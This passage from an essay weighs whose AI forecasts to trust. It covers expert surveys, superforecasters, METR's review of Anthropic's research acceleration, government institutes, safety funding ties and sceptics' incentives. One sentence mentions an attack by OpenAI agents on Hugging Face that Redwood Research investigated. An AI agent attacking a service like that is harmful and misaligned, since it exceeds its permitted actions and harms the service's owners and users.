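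Roughly one in seven of the researchers invited also chose to take part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main scientific association, read the questions and declined. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. If other sceptics also declined, the published figures are too high. Grace, who has run the survey four times, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate its methods because of misunderstandings.

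The wording of a survey question can shift forecasts by decades. In the 2016 survey, researchers gave a median date of 2061 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question came after a list of occupations and asked about automating all of them, the median was 2138. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, suspects that many respondents had never considered the question and picked a number that sounded reasonable.

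Most of these researchers have no access to unreleased models at leading labs, and their forecasts reflect that. Alexander checked the 2022 survey's predictions in 2023 and found that AI had reached nine of the 32 milestones, all earlier than the median respondent expected. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening by then. AI had passed some of these milestones before the survey began. In 2019, for example, a program had beaten leading professionals at poker, but the median respondent in 2022 expected a machine good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. Working in AI doesn't guarantee knowing its current state, since an expert in robot arms may have no reason to follow poker programs.

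Most superforecasters have no stake in an AI lab and no access to unreleased systems. In the 2022 tournament where they gave low probabilities to AI results that later happened, they also put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, against 3% for AI specialists. They underestimated what AI could do, so they may have underestimated the danger too. But extinction depends on much more than capability, so one can't simply scale up the 0.38%.

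Superforecasters have something to lose if machines become better forecasters. Good Judgment sells their predictions, and its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* disputes the description of them as "bullish" about AI forecasting and stresses that they still lead the machines. Yet the superforecasters expected AI to pass their benchmark score by 2028, earlier than the experts (2030) or the public (2033) did. Many added that passing it wouldn't prove much, which may be right but also suits people whose skill is at issue.

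### Evaluators and government institutes

METR has more access than any of these groups. Between August and October 2026, Anthropic gave it test scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and interviews with researchers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR didn't ask to use the models. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, though a rate of 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them.

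This finding went further than Anthropic's public position in August, which was that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from the private version of the same report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use that July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Someone who lowered METR's estimate because AI companies exaggerate would have adjusted it in the wrong direction, since here Anthropic was more cautious than METR. Anthropic may well have had reasons for caution, because admitting that it had crossed its own threshold would invite demands for stronger precautions.

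METR still depends heavily on what Anthropic shows it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could catch Anthropic misreading its own data but probably couldn't tell if Anthropic supplied false data, and readers can check even less.

Its other ties are subtler. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free access to their models. It also refuses donations from employees of leading labs, though its policy used to be less strict. *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, an earlier fundraising post, describes a policy that ruled out only senior decision-makers and kept lab employees' donations below half of the total. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to lab employees and that it shares a building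 with some of them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not, and notes that METR has only about 35 employees and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

These are good reasons to reject Amodei's comparison of METR to a bank regulator, but weaker reasons to think that its measurements are wrong. METR has published results that must have been unwelcome to AI companies. Its *Why donate?*, for example, describes an experiment in which experienced programmers overestimated how much AI tools helped them. The evaluators' friendships seem more likely to affect how severely they judge a company's conduct than how they calculate a growth rate.

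Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold the company's equity or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the equity condition more clearly than the operational one, because it could hardly study Anthropic's models without Anthropic's cooperation.

Epoch AI mostly tests models that anyone can use, so it needs less cooperation from AI companies. It contradicted OpenAI over o3 even though it had taken money from the company. It says much more about capabilities than about catastrophic risks.

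Taxpayers fund the British and American government institutes, which test some models before release by agreement with the companies. The institutes tend to report what models can do, such as help with hacking, without putting a number on the chance of human extinction. They can also test dangerous abilities using classified knowledge that a university doesn't have. But their governments want successful AI industries, and an agency that finds a serious threat can expect a bigger budget. The institutes also aren't fully separate from the private evaluators, since Britain's AI Security Institute helps fund METR.

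### Who pays for safety research

Much of the money for research on AI's dangers comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, have supplied most of the $7 billion it has given, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Gyges notes that Coefficient's main funders have invested in Anthropic. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Coefficient's co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. (Transformer discloses that Coefficient is its main funder.) Coefficient also gave $36 million to Redwood Research, the non-profit that investigated the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, according to Stan's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*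 (2026).

Much more money may follow. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price. A safety researcher's career could therefore depend on Anthropic's share price even if the researcher owns no shares.

This funding is most likely to bias researchers towards saying that AI is very powerful and dangerous, but that Anthropic is handling it better than its rivals. A donor who fears AI won't pay someone to show that it is harmless, and a donor who got rich from Anthropic may not want to fund a campaign to close it. Neither motive gives researchers a reason to repeat everything a lab says. Listeners have more reason to discount warnings about AI that favor Anthropic than findings that AI is weaker than people think or attacks on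 Anthropic.

Donors can produce the same pattern by choosing whom to fund, but funding doesn't always produce agreement. Open Philanthropy helped pay for the expert panel that forecast far slower progress than the lab leaders did. Murphy and colleagues found that panelists gave a near-plateau by 2030 a 28% chance, slightly more than they gave "rapid" progress. Arvind Narayanan, who also co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*, was one of the paper's co-authors.

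### What sceptics gain

Sceptics have incentives too. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna sell a book, *The AI Con*, and Gary Marcus has built a large audience by criticising AI companies. A newsletter writer whose readers subscribe to hear that AI is failing would probably lose some of them by saying it had succeeded. Gyges's attack on METR also appeared in a newsletter, and a flat "no" attracts readers more than "partly" does.

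Researchers with rival programmes have a stronger interest. Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks need to be combined with explicit symbols and rules, so every failure of a large language model supports his life's work. LeCun thinks language models are a dead end and left Meta to found a company developing an alternative. The company's investors need to believe the leading labs are on the wrong path.

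The arithmetic is the same for a critic as for a company. Suppose a critic would dismiss a claim 95% of the time when it is false and 80% of the time when it is true. A listener who initially thinks the claim is 20% likely to be true should lower that estimate only to about 17% after hearing the dismissal. The critic's motive is also no reason to believe the claim.

Sceptics usually have much less money at stake than a founder with billions in shares, so financial interest should bias them less. But a reputation can be just as hard to give up as money. Someone who has said for ten years that a method can't work will find it painful to change their mind, even if nobody is paying them.

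### Bias and ignorance

Forecasters without a stake in AI still need to know how fast the technology is moving, and the people with the least to gain have often made the largest errors. In Todd's comparison, superforecasters and the public were further off than company leaders. Most forecasters on the expert panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%.

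Suppose an insider's predicted dates for AI milestones are a year too early on average, with a standard deviation of one year. An outsider's dates are right on average, with a standard deviation of five years. The insider's typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4 years, and the outsider's is five years. A listener who knows about the insider's bias can add a year to each date, which reduces the typical error to one year.

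A listener can reduce the outsider's error only by asking more outsiders. If their mistakes were independent, the average of 25 outsiders would also have a typical error of one year. But their mistakes aren't independent, since nearly everyone underestimated progress in mathematics, and averaging doesn't remove a shared error. The correction for the insider can fail too, because it works only if the bias stays roughly constant, so it can't be used for people who keep moving their deadlines.

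So it makes sense to choose sources according to the claim.

| Group | Remaining incentives | Sees unreleased systems? | Best placed to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab staff | Shares, salary, belief in the mission | Yes | What their newest models can do |
| Former lab staff | Attention, sometimes shares in other labs | Until they left | What insiders believe and how labs behave |
| Academics such as Hinton and Bengio | Reputation, sometimes donors | Rarely | Whether published arguments about danger hold up |
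| Surveyed AI researchers | Careers in the field | Mostly not | Their own specialities, and how far experts disagree |
| Superforecasters | Demand for human forecasts | No | Laws, elections and other events with a long record |
| Government institutes | Budgets, national industry | Some | Abilities that need secret knowledge to test |
| METR | Free model access, friendships, donors | Mostly through records | Whether a company's private data support its claims |
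| Epoch AI | Grants, some company contracts | Rarely | What released models can do |
| Sceptics | Books, audiences, rival research | Mostly not | Flaws in tests, and failures that companies don't advertise |

No group has a track record of predicting AI catastrophes, because none has happened. The closest thing to a test is a dated forecast, such as Christiano's one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if the industry doesn't slow down. If November 2027 arrives without superintelligence or a slowdown, that will count only mildly against him, because he considered that outcome more likely. Someone who had put the chance of superintelligence at 1% would have given that outcome a 99% chance, compared with his 67%, so it would shift the odds toward that person by a factor of only about 1.5.
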